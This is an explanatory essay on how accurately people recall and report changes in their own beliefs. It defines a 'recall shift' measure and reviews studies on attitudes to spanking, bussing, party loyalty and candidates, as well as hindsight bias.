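# How accurately people and AI systems report changes in their own thinking

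## What a report of changed thinking claims and how it can be checked

People often describe changes in their own thinking, such as losing a faith, coming to support a policy, growing more patient or learning to reason more carefully. Listeners mostly take them at their word, but these accounts can be tested whenever someone kept evidence of the earlier state. Psychologists and political scientists have compared what people say about their past views with survey answers from years before, ratings from earlier sessions of an experiment, and diaries and letters. The same question of accuracy now arises for language models, the AI systems that produce text, because they can also describe how they have changed after developers retrain them or users argue with them.

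Take an ordinary statement: "I used to favour rent control, but the evidence moved me." It contains four claims:

1. The speaker once favoured rent control (the earlier position).
2. She does not favour it now (the current position).
3. Her view moved from for to against, and by a noticeable distance (the direction and amount of change).
4. Evidence did the moving, and not, say, a new set of friends or the purchase of a flat to let (the cause).

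The claim about how much a person's thinking has changed deserves its own check. Anyone who knows the person's earlier and current positions can subtract one from the other, but people can answer "how much have you changed?" without doing the subtraction.

### What could test each claim

Checking the earlier position requires a record, meaning evidence from the time of what someone thought, such as a survey answer, a diary entry, a letter, or the logged output of a language model. The speaker is the main source for her current position, though one can also ask her again a week later or watch how she votes.

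Measuring how much someone's thinking has changed requires two comparable records. Smith argues in *Is There Real Opinion Change?* that most change in public opinion is slow and steady, but that variation in measurement often distorts the series. Rewording a question can change people's answers even when their opinions haven't changed. Even with identical wording, two answers are weak evidence of change in one person, because people answer the same question somewhat differently on different days. In *A Theory of Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that data from only two points in time cannot separate systematic change from random fluctuation. They add that surveys that questioned the same people three or five times suggest that nearly all the instability in answers is random. In many studies, the difference between two survey answers is the best available measure of change,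 but it is still partly noise.

Cause is the hardest of the four to test. Confirming that the evidence changed a speaker's mind requires knowing what she would think today if she had never seen it, and no record contains that. Experimenters can test cause for groups by randomly assigning people to read different things, as Wolfe and Williams (2018) did in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* with texts for and against spanking. If the groups' beliefs differ afterward, the texts caused the difference, but the experiment can't show which individuals would have changed their minds anyway.

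Outside the laboratory, even explanations of why a group's views changed are usually guesses. *Assessing the impact of the Dobbs v. Jackson decision on abortion attitudes* followed Americans across the 2022 Supreme Court ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Respondents answered the same question about abortion before and after the ruling, and they also said whether their views had changed. Across the whole sample, both measures showed more movement towards support for legal abortion than away from it. The study offers only a possible explanation, which is that people may have seen more news about abortion in those months.

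For a single person, dates provide a weaker test, which can rule out a cause but not confirm one. If a woman's letter from March shows that she already opposed rent control, a report she first read in June can't be what turned her against it. A diary entry that names her reason is better evidence than an explanation she gives ten years later, but it shows only what she believed her reason was at the time. It doesn't show whether she observed that reason or worked it out afterwards.

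### Putting numbers on it

The first three claims reduce to three numbers on one scale. Call the earlier position E, the belief or rating recorded at the first date. Call the current position C, the one recorded at the later date. The recalled position, R, is what the person says at the later date that her earlier position was. Then:

- actual change = C − E (as far as the record measures it)
- recalled change = C − R
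- recall shift = (R − E) / (C − E)

A recall shift of 0 means that the person remembers her earlier position exactly, and a shift of 1 means that she remembers it as identical to her current one.

Suppose a woman rates the statement "rent control does more harm than good" on a scale from 1 (completely disbelieve) through 5 (unsure) to 9 (completely believe). She first answers 2 (E). Some years later she answers 6 (C), and when an interviewer asks what she said the first time, she says 5 (R). Her actual change is 4 points, her recalled change is 1 point, and her recall shift is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. She would say she had been unsure and then moved slightly toward belief, but her first answer was close to complete disbelief.

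Recalled change equals actual change multiplied by (1 − recall shift), so with a recall shift of 0.75, she recalls a quarter of the actual change. The recall shift can also be below 0 or above 1. If she had recalled a 1, it would be −0.25, and she would be exaggerating how much she had changed. If she had recalled a 7, it would be 1.25, and she would be remembering a change in the wrong direction.

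The ratio becomes unstable when the actual change is small. In the example, a one-point error in R changes the recall shift by 0.25. If the person's belief had moved by only one point, the same error would change the recall shift by 1, enough to make perfect memory look like no memory at all. If the belief had not moved, the denominator would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

Ratios in general have this problem. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a statistical guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, explains that when the denominator is noisy and too close to zero, the estimate "goes astray". Collecting more cases does not always help. If the numerator and denominator are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the average of many such ratios is no more informative than any one of them. The standard method also gives a finite confidence interval only when the denominator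 differs significantly from zero. Franz warns against reporting intervals only in those cases, because the stated confidence level then no longer holds.

A second problem affects only recall shift, because E appears in both its numerator and its denominator. Suppose a man's belief in the statement has always been a 6, but on the first day he ticked 5 in a hurry. He now answers 6 and recalls 6. His recall shift is (6 − 5) / (6 − 5) = 1, which makes it look as if his present view has completely replaced his memory of the earlier one, although he remembers his earlier view correctly. If most small differences between survey answers are random, cases like his will be common.

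It is sensible to report the difference R − E alongside the ratio, and to compute the ratio from group averages (the mean of R − E divided by the mean of C − E) rather than average the individual ratios. The group ratio still fails if half the group moved up and half moved down, because the mean change is then near zero however much each person changed.

### Three kinds of accuracy

A researcher who has actual and recalled change for a whole group can test the accuracy of people's accounts in several ways. She can check whether recalled change is as large, on average, as actual change. She can also check whether people recall the direction they moved in, or whether those who report the most change are the ones who changed most, which is roughly what a correlation measures. Accounts can pass one of these checks and completely fail another. In the invented table below, three people actually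 moved by 2, 4 and 6 points.

| What the three people recall | Average size | Direction | Who changed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +2, +3 | half the true size | right | right |
| +6, +4, +2 | right | right | reversed |
| −3, −2, −1 | wrong | wrong for all three | right |

In the bottom row, actual and recalled change correlate perfectly, but all three are wrong about the direction of their change.

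A claim that people can or cannot tell how they have changed means little unless it specifies how accuracy was scored. *Do people know how they've changed?* tracked people's personality traits over 16 weeks and then asked them how they had changed. Perceived and measured change correlated moderately, at 0.49 on average, yet in 39% of responses people perceived change in the opposite direction from what was measured. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* compared the average size of remembered and actual change, and found that people underestimated how much they had changed. *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events* cites earlier work on growth after adversity in which perceived growth was only weakly related to growth measured by before-and-after assessments.

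### The same answers, scored two ways

A recent dispute shows how much the choice matters. Mastroianni and Dana (2022), in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, asked Americans how public opinion had changed over the decades. They used 51 questions that pollsters had put to national samples at least ten years apart, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and gender. In the first study, 943 people each saw 20 of the questions and estimated how the public had answered at the earliest and latest dates. According to Mastroianni's informal account of the work, *You're probably wrong about how things have changed* (Experimental History), the average estimate of change was wrong on 98% of the questions. People overestimated the change on 57%, underestimated it on 20%, and got the direction wrong on another 20%. For example, they knew that more Americans would now vote for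 a woman as president than in 1978, but they greatly overestimated the rise. They thought support for banning handguns had grown since 1987, but it had fallen.

In *The accuracy of gist*, Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) combined the data from Mastroianni and Dana's study and its follow-up, 1,445 people in all, with two data sets of their own. They asked whether the attitudes people thought had changed most were the ones that really had. The correlation between average perceived change and actual change was 0.71 in Mastroianni and Dana's data, and 0.71 and 0.72 in the other two sets. Among participants who guessed that an attitude had changed, 70% on average had the direction right. When each person's answers were analyzed separately, the estimates rose with the true figures for 99% of the people in Mastroianni and Dana's data and for more than 90% in the others.

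So the same answers support both "people have little idea" and "people track change well", and both calculations are correct. Each of the 943 people answered 20 of the 51 questions, so each average rests on about 370 estimates, which is enough to make even quite modest errors statistically significant. Being "off" on 98% of questions is therefore a less serious failure than it sounds. Even on the stricter scoring, the public got the direction of change right on about four questions in five.

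A correlation is a lenient measure, because it would be the same if every participant had doubled every estimate of change. The test on individuals is even easier to pass, since any upward slope counts, however slight. The 70% figure leaves out everyone who answered "no change", whereas Mastroianni and Dana counted an average estimate of no change as a wrong direction if opinion had moved.

Researchers also disagree about where the estimates come from. Mastroianni thinks people rely on a stereotype that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal, which would lead them to get the direction of change right on many questions but overestimate its size on most. Vartanova and colleagues reply that such a general stereotype would not let people tell fast changes from slow ones. That seems right if people apply the stereotype equally to every question, but it is less clear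 if they apply it more strongly to the more partisan ones. In the follow-up study, people did overestimate the liberal shift more on questions they saw as more political. Vartanova and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot identify what information people use. They also find exceptions to their own rule, including gun laws and climate, where people may infer the change that should have followed so many shootings and so much warming.

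Which score is better depends on the use. Someone who wants to know whether a view has gone from minority to majority needs the sizes of the changes, and Experimental History reports that people were wrong about that more than half the time. The public's impression is reasonably reliable for someone who only wants to know which attitudes have moved a lot.

This dispute concerns estimates of other people's opinions. A 25-year-old participant who estimates what Americans thought in 1978 has no memory of that time to draw on. Older participants could have drawn on experience, but they were no less biased than younger ones. The dispute is a good lesson in scoring, but it provides no evidence about how well or badly people know how their own thinking has changed.

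### Past change and present belief

People can misremember how their views changed and still accurately report what they believe now. Recalled change is C − R, and only R depends on memory. The woman in the example may be right that she now stands at 6 but wrong that she once stood at 5, in which case only her account of the change is false. Showing that her report of her present belief is also false would require evidence about the present, for instance that she acts as though she believes something else, or that she adjusts her answer to please the interviewer.

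In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used choice blindness, a technique in which experimenters covertly alter a person's answer and then treat the altered answer as the person's own. Some people accept the altered answer and explain it. Such an explanation is confabulation, a sincere account that does not describe what happened. In two experiments, the first with 140 participants, Strandberg and colleagues found that a false belief about one's earlier attitude, together with confabulation, can change the attitude itself, and that the change can last.

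People who are wrong about what they used to think can therefore come to think it now. If they then report this new attitude, the report is still correct. But the finding complicates measurement, because asking people to recall an old view might shift their current one. Wolfe and Williams took the current rating first and collected the sheet before asking for the earlier one. That order protects C, but it leaves people's current answer fresh in their minds when they try to remember the old one.

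## Remembering an earlier belief after a change of mind

If an interviewer asks the woman in the rent-control example what she thought some years ago, she probably has no number stored in memory and has to estimate one. The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people do this in two steps, as Wolfe and Williams explain in their paper on beliefs about spanking. She first considers what she thinks now. She then judges how far her old view was from her present one, using an implicit theory of change, which is her assumption about whether opinions of this kind normally stay the same or shift.

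Suppose she is now at 6 on the nine-point scale. If she thinks of herself as someone whose economic views don't change, she will say that she used to be at 6 or close to it. If she thinks that everybody favours rent control when young and then learns better, she might say 2 or 3. Either answer could be correct even if she remembers nothing, because her assumption may happen to fit her history.

The theory therefore allows for errors in both directions. Someone who has changed but assumes she hasn't will remember too little change, and her recall shift will be close to 1. Someone who wrongly assumes she has changed will remember a change that never happened, which is one explanation of why people exaggerate how much a training course improved them. People usually seem to assume that their opinions are stable. *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, a student research report (Hessler,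 Simon and colleagues, 2014), cites earlier work by Ross and Michael Conway for the view that people generally see themselves as consistent in their beliefs, abilities and personality.

### Other explanations for the same mistake

People's memories of an old belief could drift towards their present one even if they don't reason in Ross's two steps, because other processes could produce much the same error. Researchers can distinguish some of these processes by experiment.

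| Explanation | What the person does | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple forgetting | Her memory has faded, so she guesses | After the same delay, people's errors depend on what they believe now |
| Anchoring on the answer just given | She has just circled a 6 and stays near it | The error is just as large when she recalls the old belief first |
| Wish to appear consistent | She knows she has changed and hides it | The error persists when she knows that someone will check |
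| Ross's two steps | She starts from her present belief and adjusts for the change she expects | People who expect to have changed a lot still remember too little change |

Ross's account also includes forgetting, since a person who remembered her old answer perfectly would not need to reconstruct it. The disagreement is over what people substitute for the parts they have forgotten.

People can also want to seem consistent to themselves. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when they hold contradictory beliefs, and they may revise their memory of an old opinion to relieve it. Warning people that their answers could be checked would deter those who are hiding a change to look good, but not those who already believe the revised memory. Hessler and colleagues repeat Ross and Conway's objection that a change of belief can make people uncomfortable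 only if they notice it, and that participants in these experiments often seem not to notice.

### Essays and discussion groups

Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell published an early experiment on this in 1970, which Nisbett and Wilson describe in their 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Bem and McConnell recorded participants' attitudes and, a week later, used a standard procedure of the time in which participants write an essay arguing against their own opinion. People who have no choice about writing the essay, or who receive a lot of money for it, keep their opinion, while people who think they chose freely tend to shift towards what they wrote. After the essay, participants were asked what their attitude had been the week before. Those who had shifted said it had been the same as their current attitude, a recall shift of about 1. Control participants reported their earlier opinions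 accurately.

The controls' accuracy is only weak evidence that they remembered their earlier opinions. Those opinions had not changed, so a control participant who repeated her current opinion would score as well as one with a perfect memory. Both groups may have forgotten equally, with errors showing up only in the people whose opinions had changed. Dean, in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, a popular account of a later experiment with the same pattern, is therefore wrong to infer from the controls' correct answers that the errors had nothing to do with forgetting.

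The later experiment, which George Goethals and Richard Reckman published in 1973, gives better evidence against simple forgetting. They asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including bussing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to make the schools racially mixed. One to two weeks later, they invited students to discuss bussing in groups. Each group had three students who were on the same side and a fourth who secretly worked for the experimenters and came with persuasive arguments for the other side.

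Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that changed students' opinions on bussing. Students who had opposed bussing became much more moderate, and most of those who had supported it ended up against it. The experimenters then asked all the students to recall their original opinions as best they could, reminding them that the experimenters had their original answers and would check. The original opponents remembered having been much more favorable to bussing than they had been. The original supporters remembered having been, on average, against it, and more strongly against it than the original opponents remembered being.

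So the two groups' relative positions were reversed in memory. Forgetting could make their answers converge toward the middle of the scale, but it wouldn't explain the reversal. The reversal would occur if both groups worked backwards from their current opinions, because the former supporters now disliked bussing more than the other group did.

The reminder that answers would be checked also makes deliberate concealment unlikely, since a student who knew she had switched sides would gain nothing from an answer the experimenters could immediately show to be false. After the experiment, no student said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought. This doesn't rule out private dissonance reduction, but the students showed little sign of the awareness that would trigger it.

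Goethals and Reckman also measured current opinion on a scale with a different form from the original. This helps against anchoring, because students could not just repeat the mark they had made a few minutes before, but it also means that the actual change can't be calculated by simply subtracting one rating from the other. According to Wolfe and Williams, students' recollections were closer to their current attitudes than to their original ones. On a common scale, that would mean a recall shift above 0.5.

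### What students remembered about spanking

Wolfe and Williams used the same scale throughout, so their results allow a proper calculation. They wanted a topic on which a text could change people's minds, and chose the question of whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They expected undergraduates to be fairly uncommitted, because few know the research, opinions vary, and most have no children.

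Students rated their belief in an online survey at the start of the semester. Wolfe and Williams invited only those who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9, which left out everyone near the middle. In the first experiment, 128 students came to the laboratory 7 to 11 weeks later, and in the second, 117 came after 6 to 10 weeks. Wolfe and Williams randomly assigned students on each side to read a text that agreed or disagreed with their belief.

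Both texts described research in about 1,900 words and discussed Sweden's national ban on spanking. The text in favour of spanking pointed to flaws in the studies that had found harm and described bad effects of the ban. The text against it covered poor long-term outcomes for children and argued that claims of more violence among Swedish teenagers after the ban were misleading.

After a break and some memory tests on the text, students gave their current belief and then circled the number they thought they had chosen at the start of the semester. For the analysis, Wolfe and Williams reversed the ratings of students who believed in spanking, so that a low number means a strong initial conviction for everyone and 5 means unsure. The recall shifts in the last column below were calculated by applying the formula to their averages.

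| Group | Earlier (E) | Current (C) | Recalled (R) | Recall shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 1, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 2, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

These averages are a better guide than the paper's significance tests, some of which appear to contain copying errors. In experiment 1, for example, the paper gives the same F statistic, 77.57, for both the change in belief and the error in recall among students who read an opposing text.

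In both experiments, students who read an opposing text moved by nearly 1.8 points, but the change they remembered, C − R, was only 0.44. On average they had not switched sides, since 4.02 and 3.92 are both still short of "unsure". They remembered which side they had been on but underestimated how sure they had been. This error is milder than the one in the bussing experiment, where supporters remembered themselves as opponents.

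### Correcting for the choice of extreme answers

A recall shift of 0.75 suggests that participants' memory of their old belief had moved three-quarters of the way toward their new one. Part of that shift comes from how Wolfe and Williams chose their participants.

When a study selects people for their extreme answers, it picks up many whose answer happened to be more extreme than usual. For example, someone whose usual answer is 4 gets in if she ticks 3 on a day when she feels strongly, but not if she ticks 5. These people's next answer will tend to be milder, whatever they read in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also affects recall, as it did for the man who ticked 5 in a hurry but remembered his real view.

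A supporting text, if it had any effect, should have made the students who read it more convinced. In experiment 1, their beliefs instead became milder by 0.42 points, and they recalled their earlier beliefs as milder by the same amount. In experiment 2, the figures were 0.32, which was not statistically significant, and 0.42. A group of people who remembered their usual views perfectly could produce recall shifts like 1.00 and 1.31, so those shifts don't necessarily show a complete failure of memory.

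Since chance decided who read which text, regression to the mean should be about equal in the two groups, and subtracting one group from the other removes it:

- Experiment 1: (1.35 − 0.42) / (1.79 − 0.42) = 0.93 / 1.37 = 0.68
- Experiment 2: (1.30 − 0.42) / (1.74 − 0.32) = 0.88 / 1.42 = 0.62

The supporting text may have strengthened some students' beliefs, so it was not a neutral comparison. But if recall shifts with belief to the same extent in both groups, this strengthening increases the numerator and denominator of each fraction by the same proportion, and the ratio does not change.

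Roughly two-thirds of the difference that the texts made to what students believed also appeared in what they remembered believing. Random assignment should have made the starting ratings equal, so one could instead ignore them and compare only the later answers, which gives 0.71 and 0.57. Differences of that size are unsurprising with about 60 students in each group.

The correction makes the effect smaller but strengthens the case against simple forgetting. Students who read an opposing text recalled a milder initial belief than those who read a supporting one, by 1.10 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Both groups had waited equally long, and their initial beliefs differed only by chance, so forgetting alone can't explain why their recall depended on what they had just read.

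Wolfe and Williams also present a statistical model in which the opposing text changes students' beliefs and that change accounts for the errors in recall. The model explains 58% of the variation in recall accuracy in the first experiment and 49% in the second. Some of that fit is built in, because the change in belief and the recall error are both calculated from the same initial rating, as are the two halves of the recall shift. The comparison between the two groups is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

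Wolfe and Williams found no sign that students who read more carefully were more likely to notice their minds changing. They timed how long students in the first experiment spent on each sentence, and tested in both experiments whether students could pick out sentences they had read. They also set short-answer questions in the first experiment, but everyone did badly on them, so in the second they asked students to list the evidence on each side instead. None of these measures predicted how accurately students recalled their earlier beliefs.

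### Recalling the old belief first

In the spanking experiments, students might have recalled an earlier rating close to their current one because they had just circled the current one. Hessler and colleagues tested whether this was so with 166 students, 16 of whose data they discarded, and a new topic, whether violence on television makes people violent. All the students had started with a strong opinion, and 2 to 12 weeks later they read a text that argued against it.

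Before the final questions, an experimenter read each student some of her answers from the first survey, supposedly to check that the files matched. Two groups heard only answers on other topics. One of these groups then gave their current belief about television violence before recalling their earlier one, as in the spanking experiments. The other group recalled their earlier belief first. The third group also heard their earlier ratings on television violence, so they only had to report their current belief.

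| | Change in belief | Error in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Current belief first | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Recall first | 2.73 | 1.98 |
| Told their earlier belief | 1.72 | (not asked) |

The group that recalled first had a larger average error, though the difference wasn't significant. If the standard deviation of 1.67 that Hessler and colleagues give is right, and the groups had about 45 people each, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.7 points either way. So recalling first could improve accuracy by about 0.2 points, but not by much more. Wolfe and Williams also say in a note to their later paper that the order didn't affect either answer in this experiment.

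This makes anchoring on a *stated* answer an unlikely cause. But changing the order of the questions doesn't prevent Ross's first step, since students could still silently consult their current belief before recalling the old one.

The experiment also adds to the evidence against deliberate concealment. The experimenter had just read out several of each student's old answers, so he obviously had the rest. Hessler and colleagues point out that participants who think a study is about memory have a reason to be accurate and little reason to look consistent.

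The report gives 2.73 as the average change both for the recall-first group and for the two recall groups together, which is impossible if the other group averaged 2.51. All of the students read an opposing text, so there is no supporting-text group to use to correct for regression to the mean. Answers also changed on topics the text did not cover (homosexuality, social media and spanking), by about one point on average, with an average recall error of 0.7 to 0.9.

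Hessler and colleagues also checked whether students' recollections followed their current or their earlier beliefs. Current beliefs predicted recollections quite well, with partial correlations of 0.60 and 0.42 in the two groups. After controlling for current beliefs, the researchers found no detectable link between earlier beliefs and recollections. Memory may still have played a part. Everyone in the study had started at one extreme, so once the researchers flipped half the ratings, as Wolfe and Williams had, the earlier answers could only be one of three neighbouring numbers. Such a narrow range can't predict much even if people's memories are decent. A study of students from across the whole scale would be a fairer test.

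Students with larger recall errors were less interested in reading more articles about television violence, whichever side the articles took (a correlation of −0.26). Hessler and colleagues suggest that people who don't realize that reading changed their minds see less point in reading more. Another possible explanation is that students who cared little about the topic answered all the questions carelessly.

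### Telling people what they used to believe

The students who had just heard their earlier rating from an experimenter reported about a third less change than the others. That was the only difference between the two groups, which had read the same kind of text.

Hessler and colleagues think the students wanted to appear consistent, perhaps more so because a person in authority had read their earlier answer to them face to face. They suggest the effect might be smaller if people could answer anonymously. They also allow that the old rating may have been information that students found hard to ignore. A third possibility is that it helped students use the scale. A student who hears that she answered 2 before will say 3 if she now feels only a little less sure, whereas without the reminder she might have said 4 for the same feeling. The smaller change would then be more accurate.

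The wish to appear consistent explains little about the errors in recall, since people make those errors even when their answers are likely to be checked and before they have stated a current belief. But it may well affect what people say they believe now if they have just been shown their old answer. A survey that shows people their previous answers will probably find less change than one that doesn't, and it isn't obvious which result is closer to the truth.

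The reminder is also relevant to an older dispute between dissonance theory and self-perception theory, Bem's proposal that people without a clear inner sense of their attitudes infer them from their own behaviour. According to Greenwald (1975), when people have their initial attitude clearly in mind, dissonance theory predicts more attitude change, because they are more aware of the conflict, and self-perception theory predicts less, because they already know what they think and have less need to infer it. The students who heard their old rating did change less. But they had read a text rather than written an essay against their own view, so they had little behaviour from which to infer an attitude, and the result is at best weak support for Bem.

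### Assumed stability or a fresh impression

Simple forgetting, anchoring on a stated answer and deliberate concealment all fit the results poorly. The one serious alternative left to Ross's account comes from Wolfe and Williams themselves, who suggest that people trying to recall an old belief use whatever comes to mind most easily. A student who has just read 1,900 words on spanking has the text and her reaction to it fresh in her mind, and little else on the subject. On this view, she doesn't need a theory about whether beliefs are stable to reconstruct her earlier belief, because she relies on what she has just read and thought.

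Both accounts predict that recall will drift towards the current belief, and Wolfe and Williams say that both could be true. Testing one against the other would require a topic on which people expect to have changed. Their memories should still drift towards the current belief if the cause is ease of recall, but away from it if Ross is right. Neither Wolfe and Williams nor Hessler and colleagues asked participants how stable they thought their beliefs were, so their data support Ross's first step better than his second.

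Many of these students may also have had very little to remember. Wolfe and Williams suggest that some of them may have formed a belief about spanking only when they took the survey. Such a student would have forgotten only clicking on a number in a long online questionnaire, which is quite different from forgetting that she used to be a socialist. Dean similarly expects long-held, strongly felt opinions to be both harder to change and easier to recall. The experiments can't settle this, because the researchers chose topics on which students would be easy to persuade. Comparisons with surveys from years earlier are a better guide, and they also show that people tend to remember their past political opinions as closer to their current ones than they were.

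As in the rent-control example, the students may still have been right about what they believed at the end. Even Nisbett and Wilson, who are otherwise very sceptical about how well people know their own minds, distinguish between knowing that one has an attitude and knowing that it has changed.

### Hindsight bias

People make a similar mistake with probabilities, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes of the trips were. Later they asked the same students to recall their estimates. They reported in 1975 that students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they thought had happened, and lower ones to outcomes they thought had not. Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political experts over many years, found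 the same bias when he asked the experts to recall their predictions.

The recall shift formula can be applied here, but there are two ways to define the current belief. Suppose a forecaster gave a treaty a 30% chance of being signed, the two countries signed it, and she now remembers saying 50%. If her current belief is 100%, because she knows the treaty was signed, her recall shift is (50 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 0.29. But a researcher could also ask her how likely the signing had been, given what anyone could have known beforehand. If she now says 60%, her recall shift is (50 − 30) / (60 − 30), or about 0.67. The same memory looks more than twice as distorted, so a figure for hindsight bias means little unless readers know which current belief was used.

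A forecaster also knows that she has since learned how things turned out, so she can't assume that she was certain all along, the way students in the bussing experiment could assume that they had always opposed bussing. If her memory drifts anyway, people can misremember what they thought without believing that their minds have stayed the same. This doesn't refute Ross, because she could still be assuming that her general view of the two countries was stable, but it fits well with the idea that people use whatever is freshest in their minds.

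## Recalled opinions against surveys kept for years

The experiments on spanking and television violence tested students a few weeks after they had stated an opinion, and many may never have held it firmly. A panel survey can test memory over years, on opinions that people formed for themselves. Interviewers ask the same people the same questions at intervals, and in a later round they also ask them what they thought in an earlier one. Researchers can then compare the recalled opinions with the original answers, without having to change anyone's mind.

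Much of this work uses one American panel. In 1965, the political scientist M. Kent Jennings and his team interviewed 1,669 high school seniors from 97 schools, along with one or both of each student's parents. Interviewers went back to the same people in 1973, 1982 and 1997, as Jennings, Markus and colleagues explain in *Youth-Parent Socialization Panel Study, 1965-1997*.

In a 1986 study, Gregory Markus used the 1973 and 1982 rounds. In both rounds, people gave their positions on issues such as welfare spending and equality for women, and said how liberal or conservative they were. In 1982 they also said where they had stood in 1973. According to the summary in *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001), people's positions were fairly stable over the nine years, but people still underestimated how much they had changed.

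Parents believed their views had changed more than their children believed theirs had, though Markus found no significant difference between the groups. Lowenthal and Loewenstein suggest that people expect to grow more conservative with age, so older people remember having been more progressive than they were. This supports Ross's theory, because simple forgetting wouldn't explain why parents remembered more change than their children. But the explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because most of the parents must have been around fifty in 1973 and so were recalling their middle age rather than a radical youth.

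### Party loyalty

Political scientists have long treated loyalty to a party as one of the most durable political attitudes, so one might expect people to remember changing it. *Reconstructing Past Partisanship* (Niemi, Katz and Newman 1979), a draft of a paper published the following year, tested this with four panel surveys. Interviewers asked people which party they identified with, whether they had ever identified differently, and if so, how and when they had changed. Niemi and colleagues used these answers to work out which party each person claimed to have supported at the time of an earlier interview, then compared that with what the person had said in that interview. They counted only moves between Democrat, Republican and independent.

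The last two columns below give the share of people who reported a change, first among those whose answers had changed and then among those whose answers had not.

| Panel | Answers changed | Reported a change | Changers who reported one | Non-changers who reported one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, 1956–60 | 22.9% | 3.1% | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| National, 1972–76 | 25.8% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| Parents, 1965–73 | 23.4% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 4.5% |
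| Students, 1965–73 | 42.2% | 25.2% | 32.6% | 16.3% |

In the 1972–76 panel, about a quarter of people changed their answer about party loyalty, and 91% of those who did said they had never changed. The questions left some past positions ambiguous, especially for independents who leaned towards a party, but only four of the 34 people who switched from one party to the other reported the switch correctly. Even among people who followed public affairs most of the time, at least 14% misreported their 1972 loyalty.

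The former students were more likely than the other groups to report a change, whether or not they had changed, and they had the highest error rate of the four groups. A third of those who had changed said so, but one in six of those who had not changed also reported a change, compared with about one in 25 in the 1972–76 panel. In all four panels, people who had changed were roughly two to three times as likely to report a change as people who hadn't. Someone interviewed at 18 and again at 26 may well assume that her politics have changed.

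People's accounts of their political history also varied between interviews. Interviewers asked members of the 1972–76 panel for this history three times, and over half gave inconsistent accounts. A quarter contradicted themselves on whether they had ever changed.

### Remembering the country's change as one's own

People can also remember changes that didn't happen. In *Recalling Attitudes*, Smith (1982) looked for such errors in the General Social Survey, a long-running series of interviews with American adults. In 1982, interviewers asked people their views on communism, school bussing, and laws against marriage between black and white people. After each answer, they asked what the person had thought ten years earlier.

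Nobody had recorded these people's views in 1972, so Smith compared their memories with the answers a different sample gave in 1972 or 1973. Smith first weighted the 1982 answers so that both groups had the same mix of birth years. This comparison can show whether a generation misremembers its views, but not which members do.

People's recalled opinions on bussing closely matched the old survey. But opinion on bussing had hardly changed, so people could have got this right by repeating their current view.

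Respondents had more trouble recalling their views on interracial marriage. In 1972, 39.3% of white respondents favoured laws against it. Ten years later, the figure for the same birth cohorts was 40.5%, which is no real change, but 47.0% said they had favoured such laws in 1972. As a group, they wrongly remembered becoming more tolerant. The country as a whole had become more tolerant because younger people had replaced older ones. Smith suggests that people sometimes infer their old attitudes from what they know about changes in national opinion, which would explain this error.

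The share of respondents who remembered having thought communism the worst form of government was 26.5 percentage points higher than the share who had said so at the time. Americans were less hostile to communism during the détente of the early 1970s than in 1982, but respondents remembered having been more hostile. Smith guesses that they were thinking of the McCarthy era, two decades earlier.

Most individuals still reported no change. On interracial marriage, 93.3% gave the same answer for 1982 and 1972, and on bussing 91.9% did. When interviewers in the early 1970s asked people these questions twice, about four to six weeks apart, only 86.3% and 85.5% gave the same answer both times. So people's current opinions matched what they remembered thinking ten years earlier more often than answers matched between two interviews weeks apart. The few who did recall a change made the group's recall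 less accurate. Smith notes that the current answers, reweighted, would have estimated 1972 opinion more closely than the recalled answers did.

### Two election campaigns

Lowenthal and Loewenstein's study covered only two months. Their interviewers telephoned voters in Pennsylvania in mid-August 1996 and reached 163 of them again in mid-October. Voters rated their support for welfare reform, the importance of the environment, and the two main presidential candidates, Bill Clinton and Bob Dole, on scales from 0 to 100. In August they also estimated the chance that each rating would move by at least 10 points, and in October they said whether their positions had changed.

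About half of the ratings moved by 10 points or more. Most voters remembered no change, and those who did remember one were hardly more likely to be the ones who had changed. The percentages below follow from the published table:

| Topic | Changers who recalled a change | Non-changers who recalled a change |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare reform | 17% | 20% |
| Environment | 15% | 11% |
| Clinton | 27% | 22% |
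| Dole | 25% | 29% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The voters' predictions in August were slightly more accurate than their memories in October. They also underestimated how much they would change, but on the environment, 27% of those who later changed had predicted a change, compared with 11% of those who didn't change. Voters may have some idea of how unsettled their opinions are, even if they later fail to notice that those opinions changed.

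A study during the 2016 US presidential election examined what people draw on when they recall their past opinions. In May, 602 Americans recruited online rated Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders from 0 (completely unfavourable) to 100 (completely favourable). Shortly before the election, 414 of them rated the candidates again and then tried to recall their ratings from May.

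Democrats who had wanted a nominee other than Clinton rated her 42.1 on average in May and 50.6 in the autumn. They remembered their May rating as 46.9, a recall shift of 0.57.

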